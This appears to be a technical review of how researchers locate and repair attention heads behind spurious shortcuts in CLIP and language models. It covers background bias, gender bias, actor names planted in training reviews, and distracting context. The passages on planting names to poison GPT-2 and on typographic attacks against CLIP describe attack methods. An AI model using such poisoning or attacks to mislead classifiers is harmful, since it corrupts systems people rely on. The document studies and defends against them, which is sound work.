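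According to the abstract, the method achieves a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy over other training-free methods. But on Waterbirds, the full method beats the best of them by 5.2 points with ViT-B, 1.3 with ViT-L and 10.6 with ViT-H.

The comparison with TextSpan depends on whose figures we use. Yeo and colleagues measured 61.8% for TextSpan in ViT-L, but Gandelsman and colleagues reported 72.9%, which would cut Locate-Then-Correct's lead from 12.8 points to 1.7. In the other two models, TextSpan scored higher in the rerun than in the original paper. The zero-shot baselines also differ, by 13 points in ViT-H, so the setups can't have been identical.

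In the rerun, ablating the heads that Locate-Then-Correct finds works about as well on ViT-B and ViT-H as ablating the heads a person picks from TextSpan's descriptions, but it does 10 points worse on ViT-L. Locate-Then-Correct avoids manual labelling, but its lead over TextSpan comes from amplification.

The repair that raised ViT-B's worst-group accuracy probably lowered its accuracy on landbirds on land, which the worst-group figure doesn't show. After the repair, average accuracy is 74.6%, only 1.3 points above the worst group. Landbirds on land make up 39% of the test images, so if the average counts every image equally, the repaired CLIP model can classify at most 77% of them correctly. Gandelsman and colleagues measured 96.1% on this group in an unmodified ViT-B.

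### Other backgrounds and trained classifiers

Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so Yeo and colleagues also tested on CounterAnimal, which has photographs of 45 animal classes in common and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. They reused the spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds. Accuracy in the unusual surroundings rose from 54.8% to 55.2% in ViT-B, from 66.1% to 66.3% in ViT-L and from 72.7% to 73.8% in ViT-H. TextSpan, RoboShot and Ortho-Cali all did worse than unmodified CLIP. But with 5,926 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.6 points, and only the gain in ViT-H exceeds that. Part of the difficulty is that amplification requires two specified classes to contrast, and here CLIP chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

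The method combines well with training. JTT ("just train twice") normally trains one model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model that sees those examples more often. Yeo and colleagues skipped the first round of training and used CLIP's own predictions to find the mismatched images. They then trained a small classifier on CLIP's image vectors, with those images repeated 90 or 100 times, and applied both head corrections after training.

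| Worst-group accuracy in % | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 35.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.2 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| JTT | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| JTT with head corrections | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

The contrastive adapter is another small trained network on top of CLIP. In ViT-B, the ordinary classifier did worse than zero-shot CLIP, presumably because it learned the correlation in the Waterbirds training set. Adding the head corrections to JTT gained 14.1 points in ViT-B, 8.0 in ViT-L and 3.4 in ViT-H, and average accuracy rose in all three models. The comparison has no random-head control and doesn't separate ablation from amplification.

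JTT alone beats the training-free version of Locate-Then-Correct by 7 points on ViT-L and 14 on ViT-H. Someone with labelled images and the means to train a small classifier should therefore train one first, and treat the head corrections as an addition.

### Gender and occupation

To test a different kind of spurious feature, the researchers used GenderBias-VL, a collection of generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. They used 25 occupations to locate the heads and the other 152 for testing. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between images of men and images of women, so lower is better. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, for the ten occupations where unmodified CLIP was most biased.

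| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Ablation of spurious heads only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Amplification of target heads only | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both, on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |
| TextSpan | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |

Amplification again helps more than ablation. Surprisingly, applying both corrections to random heads reduced the bias more than ablating the located gender heads did in all three models. In ViT-H, correcting random heads came within 6 points of the full method on the right heads.

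This may be because the researchers chose the ten occupations with the largest gaps in the unmodified model, and almost any sizeable change to the model is likely to shrink those gaps. Over all occupations, the random corrections reduced the average gap from 16.3 to 12.2 points in ViT-B, barely changed it in ViT-H and increased it from 12.9 to 14.6 in ViT-L. Ablating the located heads reduced it in every model, to between 10.7 and 12.4 points. A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse at recognising both men and women, and the table shows only the gaps. So the fall from 74 to 44 in ViT-B is weak evidence that the ablated heads were the source of the bias.

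There is better evidence for one of these heads, layer 23, head 4, which the method picked in ViT-L. TextSpan describes it with phrases such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) found the same head with a different method. It compared each head's average output for an occupation with text vectors for that occupation and for gender, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations.

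Before any change, the model recognised 37.2% of male doctors and 13.4% of female doctors, and labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. Ablating this head nearly doubled the share of female doctors it recognised, to 26.3%, and left the share of male doctors about the same. Cramér's V measures how strongly the predicted occupation depends on gender, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating this head and three others lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381.

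The control is stricter than one that draws random heads from anywhere in the model, because late layers affect the output more. But Yasser and colleagues chose their selection thresholds from 2,400 combinations, using the evaluation images to find the lowest V without a loss of accuracy. This gave the selected heads an advantage over the random sets.

The repair also lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points. Of the 19 occupations with a significant gender difference, 11 improved and 7 got worse. The same procedure failed for age. Ablating the three heads it selected slightly increased the age bias for guards, the occupation where that bias was strongest. Yasser and colleagues suggest that information about age may be spread over many heads, or that their ranking doesn't work for age. They recommend ablation for diagnosis and advise against using it as a repair.

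A head that carries the background can be useful on another task, as with the location heads on Country-211. On Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues find that layer 22, head 2 in ViT-L, one of TextSpan's location heads, most clearly represents the background. On the occupation images, their method selects the same head as a target head, presumably because a workplace is good evidence of someone's occupation. The words most associated with the head on those images include "office", "laundry" and "construction".

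### Heads that link the background to the class

The spurious heads that the method finds on Waterbirds don't seem to be the ones that best represent the background. To find the heads that do, Yeo and colleagues had CLIP name the background instead of the bird, and used the method to select the heads that scored highest on correct answers. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head for the background was in layer 11, whereas the main spurious head for birds was head 10 in layer 10.

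They then ablated each group of heads. Removing the background heads greatly reduced CLIP's ability to name the background, but removing the spurious heads found in the bird task reduced it much less. Removing the spurious heads also had little effect in a harder test, where CLIP had to name bird and background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". The researchers concluded that these heads encode the association between background and bird class, rather than the background or the bird itself.

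For example, suppose the direction from "landbird" to "waterbird" is (1, 0) and the direction from "land" to "water" is (0.28, 0.96). A background head that writes (0.56, 1.92) adds 2 towards "water" but only 0.56 towards "waterbird". A second head also responds to the lake but writes (1.5, 0), which adds 1.5 towards "waterbird" and 0.42 towards "water". Ablating the second head removes most of the background's influence on the bird decision, and CLIP can still detect water in the picture. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit both ablation results.

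To see what the heads respond to, the researchers had a language model caption the images and calculated how much each caption word matched a group of heads. In ViT-B, the target heads matched words such as "tern", "gull" and "warbler", and the background heads matched "forest", "beach" and "lake". The association heads matched both kinds of words, including "pond", "lake", "warbler" and "beak". Heatmaps for these heads also covered both the bird and its surroundings.

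The ablation evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the background heads because they contributed most to naming the background, so removing them was bound to hurt that task most. The small drop on the combined task might mean only that other heads supply the same information. A more direct test would patch activations between matched images and separately measure the change in the bird answer and the background answer.

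If association heads exist, text descriptions don't identify them reliably. In ViT-L, the main association head is layer 23, head 14, and TextSpan's first descriptions for it are "An image with dogs", "Majestic soaring birds" and "Graceful swimming fish". Someone looking for location heads wouldn't ablate it, and might even mistake it for a target head. In ViT-B, they would probably ablate the association head, because its descriptions mention a lake, farmland and a garden pond. Ablating association heads has a practical advantage over ablating background heads, because CLIP can still recognise scenes when a user asks about them.

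The pattern did not recur for gender. The heads that mattered for naming a person's gender were exactly the ones the method had identified as the source of the errors on occupations. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this is because a background fills more of the image than the visual signs of gender do, but they don't test the idea. Because only one of the two datasets showed a separation, we can't tell how common association heads are.

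### The need for group labels

To find mismatched images, Locate-Then-Correct needs class and background labels for every image it uses. TextSpan, RoboShot and Ortho-Cali don't need such labels for individual images, which gives Locate-Then-Correct an advantage in the comparison. Yeo and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which CLIP predicts the labels for the spurious feature.

On the occupation images, CLIP recognised gender with 99% accuracy, and its labels gave the same results as true labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 75.5% in ViT-L and 73.7% in ViT-H, slightly higher than with true labels. In ViT-B it fell from 73.3% to 61.8%, just below TextSpan. ViT-B is also the model in which the method needed most of the labelled images and confused the two kinds of head when it used all of them. A few wrong background labels may therefore change which heads it selects.

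Predicted labels save work, but a person still has to identify the spurious feature, such as the background, before CLIP can label it. The method also needs the true classes to tell errors from correct predictions. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that adapt the output of a frozen model, arguing that asking a language model to name the spurious feature only replaces one source of outside knowledge with another. On datasets with several spurious features, such methods did worse than an ordinary linear classifier with no correction, even when given accurate descriptions of those features.

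## Heads that follow shortcuts in language models

Language models also pick up spurious features, such as an actor's name that appears mostly in favourable film reviews. Such features are easier to study in text because researchers can plant the name in the training data and know exactly how strongly it correlates with the label. They can later swap it for another name without changing the rest of the review.

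### How text differs from images

In a vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other patch. GPT-2, Llama and most other models that generate text are causal, meaning each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. These models predict the next word from the state of the last token, which plays the same role as the CLS token in a vision transformer.

This order affects how to interpret an attention map. In "Adam Sandler is wonderful in this", the state at "wonderful" may already contain information about Sandler, so a head that attends only to "wonderful" could still be picking up the actor's name. The state at "Sandler" can't contain anything about "wonderful", which comes later. Image patches also exchange information, but in both directions.

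In text, the irrelevant feature is a word or passage rather than an image region, so an auditor can add up the attention on its token positions without a pixel mask. Matched inputs are easy to write, but a substituted word should have the same number of tokens as the original, or all later tokens shift and the two runs no longer line up. Attention sinks are also a bigger problem in language models. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the last token of a prompt gave 64 to 80% of its attention to the first token and itself, depending on the model, which left only 20 to 36% for all the other tokens.

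### Causal mediation of gender bias

An early form of activation patching comes from Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared two continuations. "Was caring" fits the stereotype that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" makes her the farmer. The measure of bias is

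y = p(was screaming) / p(was caring)

Replacing "she" with "he" changes y, and the relative change in y is the total effect. To find out how much of this effect passes through one head, the researchers kept "she" in the text but gave the head the attention weights it has when the text contains "he". They call the resulting relative change in y the indirect effect, which here includes anything the head adds directly to the output. If y rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the indirect effect would be 0.6/0.5 − 1 = 0.2. Because they replaced only the weights, the experiment tests whether it matters which words a head attends to.

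In the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, changing ten heads had the same effect as changing all 144. The other 134 can still matter, because many heads reduced the effect, and a search that picks the heads with the largest positive contributions can reach the overall total before it includes any that reduce it. On these sentences, the total effect was 0.12 in the smallest trained model, with 82 million parameters, and 1.05 in the largest, with about 1.6 billion. It was 0.07 in a version of GPT-2 with random weights, so the bias came from training.

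### Actor names planted in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) applied the later tools to a shortcut of known strength. They took IMDB film reviews, used software to find actors' names, and cut each review to two sentences, around a name if there was one. They then replaced names in some of the positive training reviews with one actor's name, and in some of the negative ones with another's, matching the gender of the original name. They chose the actors arbitrarily, and one pair was Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler.

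They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 of these reviews. They prompted it for the sentiment with two options, A for negative and B for positive, and compared only its scores for "A" and "B". They tested it on about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four trained models, when 0.3% of the training reviews contained the planted names.

| | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
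|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative reviews | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A name from the opposite class therefore lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, although only about 72 training reviews contained the shortcut. (The paper gives this share as 0.03% in one place, but 72 reviews are 0.3%.) Accuracy fell by 10.9 points when 0.1% of training reviews contained the names, and by 71.6 points when 1% did.

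The researchers also varied how consistently a name went with one label. When 90% of its appearances had the same label, accuracy still fell by 19.2 points. When the name appeared equally often with both labels, making it irrelevant but no longer spurious, accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

### Finding the heads that read the names

To locate the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews containing the name planted in negative reviews, and made a copy of each with that name replaced by a random one of the same length and gender. They then used path patching between the two versions to measure each component's direct effect on the output. Head 2 in layer 11 had the largest effect, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10 (counting from 0, so layer 11 is the last). The researchers call these three Label Heads. No MLP had a significant direct effect.

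In the second round of patching, the researchers looked for the components that supply the Label Heads with information. They found that the MLPs mattered, especially the one in the first layer. They conclude that the MLPs add information associated with the actor at the position of the name, and that the Label Heads copy it to the last token as evidence for a label.

They checked this by inserting only the activations along this path into reviews with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, while planting the name itself lowered it to 63.5%. The path therefore accounts for a little over half of the drop. On negative reviews, where the same name raises accuracy, the path accounts for 69% of the gain. The rest of the effect must travel through other parts of the network.

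The Label Heads give too much weight to label information stored at the name. The paper describes this as a premature decision, made before the model has processed the complete input. That is true of the stored information, because a causal model computes the state at the name without access to anything later in the review. But the heads act in the last layers and at the last token, when the rest of the review is also available. The shortcut also doesn't always determine the prediction, since the model still correctly classified 54.3% of the positive reviews with the misleading name.

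The important heads also varied between trained models. Head 2 in layer 11 was among the top three for three of the four pairs of actors, alongside different heads each time. When the planted names were rarer, more components were involved, and at the lowest frequencies the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones. Tracing a shortcut to a few heads may therefore depend on the shortcut being strong.

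### Head-based Token Attribution

The patching experiments require knowing the shortcut in advance. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) instead works back from the heads to the words, using a single run of the model.

It first measures each head's direct push towards one label with the two-class logit lens. With w_A and w_B as the labels' rows of the unembedding matrix, the push of a vector z towards A is

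LD(z) = z·(w_A − w_B)

HTA computes this for every head's output at the last token and keeps the heads whose push, in either direction, exceeds a threshold. For each of these heads, it then takes the state xᵢ of each token as the head receives it, multiplies it by the head's merged value and output matrix W, and computes LD again. This gives the push the head would produce if it read only that token. Multiplying by the attention weight αᵢ gives the token's actual share, and adding up over the selected heads gives its score:

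HTA(i) = Σ αᵢ LD(xᵢW)

Suppose two heads pass the threshold. The first gives "Sandler" a weight of 0.5 and a push towards "negative" of 4, and gives "wonderful" a weight of 0.1 and a push of −2. The second gives "Sandler" a weight of 0.2 and a push of 3, and gives "wonderful" a weight of 0.3 and a push of −1. "Sandler" then scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, and "wonderful" scores 0.1 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.5. Gandelsman and colleagues use essentially the same split by head and token for CLIP, but with the difference between two sentences instead of two labels.

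To test HTA as a detector, the researchers used two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the planted name and one with a random name, and compared the scores of the two names. They compared HTA with two established methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients. LIME removes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

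One measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a planted name scores higher than a random one. HTA and LIME did about equally well on it, and both beat Integrated Gradients. The other measure was Cohen's d, the distance between the two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. A larger d leaves more room for choosing a cut-off. In the paper's illustration, doubling d from 4 to 8 raises the AUROC only from 0.998 to 1. HTA did better on this measure. It also takes much less compute than LIME, which needs 1,000 or 3,000 runs per review (the paper gives both numbers).

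The test is easier than real detection because the researchers already knew which word to look at. It shows that planted names score higher than random names, but an auditor would have to find an unknown shortcut among all the words in a review. HTA also gives high scores to words that express a real opinion. On reviews without planted names, its top five words per review included as many sentiment words as LIME's did.

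It also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, the rating "4/10" in the text of a review. HTA gave the high score to "10" because the model can interpret the rating only after processing both numbers. Scoring the token where the model combines information can also mislead an auditor, because if the model computes its assessment of a whole sentence at the full stop, HTA will assign the score there and reveal little about which words led to that assessment.

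### Switching the Label Heads off

Finally, Eshuijs and colleagues ablated the Label Heads and tested the model again. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after.

| | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 97.7 → 89.4 | 82.5 → 82.2 | 62.9 → 81.4 |
| Negative reviews | 31.6 → 61.8 | 72.5 → 73.1 | 88.7 → 74.8 |

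The average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6. Accuracy in the worst group almost doubled, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Accuracy fell where the name had agreed with the label, as it did on most matching backgrounds when Gandelsman and colleagues removed location heads from CLIP.

This is good evidence for the proposal to find and correct such heads. The heads attend to an irrelevant word, patching shows that they carry it into the decision, and removing them helps on data where the correlation is reversed. But the repair is incomplete, since a misleading name still lowers performance on negative reviews by 11 points. The figures before ablation match those of a single trained model, the one with Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, and the paper reports no control with random heads. The conditions were also favourable, because the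 shortcut was one name per class, it had no exceptions in training, and the researchers knew what it was. They say that other kinds of shortcut may work differently.

### Heads that copy distracting context

Irrelevant text in the prompt can also cause a language model to make mistakes. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random word. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, if "Japan is in Asia" comes before a question about which continent Greece is on, "Asia" becomes a more likely answer. This tendency probably helps models predict text during training, since words in ordinary text tend to recur.

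To find the heads responsible, they attached a switch to every head of Llama-3.1-8B and trained all 1,024 switches together, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The training minimises the score of the distracting token minus the score of the correct one, with a penalty to keep the set of heads small. Causal head gating also fits all heads jointly, but it allows a head to be partly on, whereas each switch here is fully on or fully off when the model runs. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation.

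For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. For other relations, it selected between 30 and 110. Without a distracting sentence, the correct capital's logit was 10.8 higher than the distracting capital's. Adding the distracting sentence reduced this gap to 7.7, and zeroing the 36 heads raised it to 13.2. The distracting token's average rank fell from 38 to 1,290. On tasks that depend on examples in the prompt, such as translation and spelling correction, accuracy fell by at most 3 points.

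However, the correct capital already ranked first on average, with or without the distraction, so zeroing the heads changed the lower-ranked candidates much more than the answers. Zeroing also gave the correct capital a larger lead than it had without any distraction, so the intervention does more than undo the harm.

Niu and colleagues concluded that each relation has its own entrainment heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) tested this in the same model with 19 kinds of relation. Its score for a set of heads is the lead regained by zeroing them, divided by the lead lost to the distraction, so 1 means full recovery. The top 80 heads from a search on one relation scored 1.40 on that relation, and 80 heads from a search on a mixture of relations scored 1.46 on average. Heads that the separate searches rarely shared scored 0.08. Most of the effect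 seems to come from shared heads, although heads found on one relation still worked best on that relation. The top 20 heads from the mixed search scored only 0.21, so testing just a few heads would have suggested that the shared heads hardly mattered.

Whether less copying leads to better answers is a separate matter. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, ran the search for 16 relations in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each with and without instruction tuning. They measured how much more likely a whole sentence becomes after appearing in the prompt, and compared three sets of heads:

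| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context, % | Accuracy with distracting context, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Separate set for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared set, 2 to 4% of heads | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Random set of the same size as the shared set | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |

The separate sets removed almost all of the copying but restored only 1.4 of the 16.8 points of accuracy lost to the distraction, and they lowered accuracy by 6.8 points when there was no distraction. The shared set removed about half of the copying and restored 3.8 points. These heads do copy, and the random control shows that the right heads were found, but the copying explains only part of the errors.

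### Attention drawn away from the question

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, suggest another part of the explanation. They studied sentences that have nothing to do with the question, such as "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". This sentence offers no rival answer, but it still lowers the score of "Berlin". To find the heads involved, they combined attention with the direct contribution to the correct answer:

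s = average of a × max(0, d_without − d_with)

Here a is the attention from the last token to the irrelevant sentence, and the two values of d are the head's contribution to the correct answer without and with that sentence. If a head gives the sentence 0.4 of its attention and its contribution drops from 1.5 to 0.5, it scores 0.4. If its contribution doesn't drop, it scores 0, however much it attends to the sentence.

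The high-scoring heads did write words related to the distraction, but their support for the correct answer fell mainly because they contributed less from the question. Attention weights add up to 1, so attention on the irrelevant sentence leaves less for the rest of the text. Ablating such a head would also remove what it still contributes from the question. Kukreja and colleagues instead blocked the attention from the last token to the added text in about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and left the heads otherwise intact. This recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

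The researchers had excluded heads that retrieve useful information from the prompt, and the models kept most of the benefit of helpful context. They also tried a broader intervention, restoring the outputs of all heads in the middle layers to their values without the added text. This recovered 41 to 90% of the lost score for the correct answer, but when the context was helpful, it removed 45 to 87% of the benefit.

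Shortcuts can also override a word that the model has processed correctly. For prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", Llama-3.1-8B scored the right answer above the wrong one only 50.5% of the time, about chance level. Yet adding the negation shifted its scores in the right direction in 97.4% of cases. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in later layers that promotes words associated with "amphibian". From a chosen layer onwards, they let each token attend only to itself and the first token, which raised accuracy to 67.8%. They report the best layer for each model, so this is a somewhat optimistic estimate of the gain, and restricting attention in whole layers doesn't show which heads caused the errors.

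### Model sizes

The actor-name study used a 12-layer GPT-2 (about 117 million parameters). The searches for heads that cause distraction covered models from GPT-2 XL (about 1.6 billion parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. Liu and Chu measured entrainment in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they switched off heads only in those with 7 to 9 billion. None of these studies examined individual heads in the large models of 2026. Doing so requires access to a model's internal states, which outside researchers have only when a company publishes the weights.

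Results for smaller models are hard to extrapolate to larger ones, because distraction doesn't change uniformly with size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost that a false statement gave to the wrong answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The paper measured only the models' outputs, so it is unknown whether the same kinds of heads cause the copying in the smallest and largest models.

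## Removing, reweighting or retraining heads to improve robustness

Repairs range from switching off a few heads in a trained model to removing heads and retraining the network with those that remain. For some repairs, an auditor needs only examples of the irrelevant feature, while others require labelled images in which the spurious correlation no longer holds.

### Switching off heads that read text

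Text in an image can easily mislead CLIP. If someone writes "goose" on a picture of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. CLIP presumably learned to rely on written words because web captions often repeat the words visible in an image.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the heads that carry such words into the prediction. They pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little text of their own. For each head, they then computed

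T = Σ (CLS attention to text patches) / (CLS attention to all patches)

where the sum runs over the photographs. A high T only makes a head a flagged head, so the researchers went down the ranking and tested each one by setting what it adds to the CLS token to zero. They left the head switched off if this raised accuracy on ImageNet-100-typo, a set of ImageNet pictures with the name of a wrong class written on each. The search stopped when accuracy on the original pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

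It switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of the 384 in ViT-L. (The paper lists 288 heads for ViT-L, apparently counting 12 per layer instead of 16.) The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after.

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-G | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 74.4 → 75.0 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 |
| Pictures with a wrong word | 46.9 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 61.9 → 78.6 |
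| Same pictures, all heads on, text blurred | 68.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Recognising written words | 55.5 → 25.0 | 65.8 → 35.5 | 63.5 → 51.3 | 65.1 → 51.4 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on pictures with a misleading word and fell by less than one point on the original pictures. It also rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections of real-world attacks that the search had not used, such as objects with a wrong word on a sticky note. The largest drop on other ordinary datasets was 1.7 points, when ViT-L classified aircraft types.

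The repaired models are much worse at recognising words, as the last row shows, so the same heads are target heads when CLIP needs to read signs or labels. Hufe and colleagues recommend the repaired models only where misleading text is a bigger risk than losing the ability to read.

Skin cancer detection may be such a case. On one melanoma dataset, written labels lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on skin photographs from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4%, and accuracy without the labels stayed about the same.

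### Do these heads respond to text?

Because the text in the photographs used to rank heads was always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of every image would also get a high T. Hufe and colleagues have evidence that the highest-scoring head in ViT-B doesn't do this. ImageNet-100-typo places words at random positions, and the head's total attention to patches still distinguished images with an added word from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.887. Many of the originals that seemed to be false positives contained watermarks or copyright notices.

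*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* tested the same question by changing what appears in a border beside the image. Scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16, so the heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. But in the same model, a plain border predicted the effects of switching off single heads about as well as text did, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.57. Some of its "text heads" may therefore be heads that attend to borders. In the much larger ViT-H/14, borders without writing did not predict which heads mattered.

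The paper also offers a way to find these heads without labels. It trains a small encoder for each head, which rewrites the head's output as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. For each feature, the method finds the images that activate it most and uses CLIP to measure how similar those images are. The images for a mallard feature are similar, while those for a writing feature include book covers, watermarks and shop signs that otherwise have little in common. Heads whose features have unusually low similarity are candidates.

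Low similarity could have other causes, so the researchers compared the ranking with the gain from suppressing each head alone on separate images. The rank correlation was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in ViT-H/14. Across five models, suppressing the selected heads raised average accuracy on a set of fewer than 200 sticky-note attack images from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.0 point. Using the heads from *Dyslexify* instead gave 63.7% on the attack images, although *Dyslexify* originally reported 70.7%.

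A smaller change is to suppress a head only when it is unusually active. For each image, the method measures the length of the vector that the head adds to the CLS token and compares it with the head's usual range on images without text. This reduced the average accuracy loss on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but lowered accuracy on the sticky-note attacks from 82.4% to 76.8%.

Two simpler defences don't change any heads. One runs a text detector on the image and blurs any text it finds. As the table shows, blurring worked better than switching off heads in all five models, and accuracy on the original pictures changed by at most 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every image, whereas switching off heads adds no computation after the initial search.

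The other, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), learns an extra token for the text prompts and doesn't change CLIP itself. When Hufe and colleagues compared it with switching off heads in ViT-L, it did worse on two of the three collections of real-world attacks, but 22 points better on the third. Locating the heads therefore produced a good defence against misleading text, but not clearly the best one.

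### Searching for harmful heads

An auditor who doesn't know which feature is causing trouble can look for heads that make a model worse. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with the Attention Ablation Technique (AAT) in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*. They use CLIP to find the image that matches a caption, or vice versa. They measure performance by recall, the share of searches in which the right answer is among the first 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over the three cut-offs.

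AAT weakens a head without switching it off completely. It multiplies the attention to all image patches by β = 0.1, then rescales each row of weights to add up to 1, which moves attention to the CLS token. If the patches had 50% of the attention, their share falls to 9%. If they had 90%, it falls to 47%, because 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1) = 0.47. The same β can therefore weaken some heads much more than others, depending on how much attention they originally gave the patches.

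The first version of AAT chooses heads with a genetic algorithm. A candidate solution is a string of ones and zeros, one for each head, where 1 means that the head is suppressed. The algorithm starts with a population of such strings, 48 for ViT-B, and scores each by

F = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ⁺ − maxⱼ sᵢⱼ⁻)

Here sᵢ⁺ is the similarity between caption i and its own image, and sᵢⱼ⁻ is the caption's similarity to a wrong image j. If the right image scores 0.31 and the highest-scoring wrong image scores 0.29, the caption contributes 0.02. The algorithm favours strings with high scores, combines parts of them, flips some entries at random and repeats the process for up to 100 generations. The wrong images include those the unmodified model ranked highest and random ones that change every generation.

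The second version uses gradients. Each head gets a factor βᵢ = sigmoid(5αᵢ), where αᵢ starts at 1, so βᵢ starts at 0.993 and the head is almost unchanged. Training adjusts only the αᵢ values, using CLIP's original objective of matching images to captions. Both versions need about 1,000 image–caption pairs. For ViT-B on eight graphics cards, the gradient version took 2 minutes and the genetic version took 30.

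The table gives results for ViT-B in per cent. The last two rows show how often the right image came first.

| | Unmodified | Genetic search | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding images from captions (MS COCO), mean recall | 58.9 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 68.1 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| Finding natural images (ReCoS) | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| Finding images of code, calculations or Chinese text (ReCoS) | 17.1 | 14.6 | 14.3 |

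For ImageNet, Lin and colleagues added 500 ImageNet images with matching captions to the search data. The paper's largest gain, 11.1 points of mean recall, was for a version of CLIP trained on Chinese captions. The last row shows that performance fell on images unlike the everyday photographs used in the search, a drop the other tests would not have shown. It fell most on pictures of computer code, where the genetic version went from 27.7% to 20.3%.

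### Are harmful heads the ones that read irrelevant features?

Lin and colleagues suggest that harmful heads may carry spurious cues or noise from the web data. Their search doesn't test this, because it measures whether suppressing a head improves matching without checking which patches the head attends to or which features it carries. A head could instead lower recall because it gives a relevant feature too much weight, or because its output disturbs a later layer.

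The number of suppressed heads is also a poor guide to how many are harmful. On average, the genetic search suppressed 31% of the heads in ViT-B and 40% in ViT-H. But its score doesn't penalize suppressing a head that makes no difference, so such heads can be suppressed or kept by chance. When the researchers suppressed the heads of the Chinese ViT-B one at a time, many of the results in the early layers were within 0.3 points of the original recall of 79.9%. Suppressing together all the heads whose individual suppression had helped did raise recall on separate test images, from 81.1% to 82.6%, so at least some of the gain is real. The paper doesn't report the effect of suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

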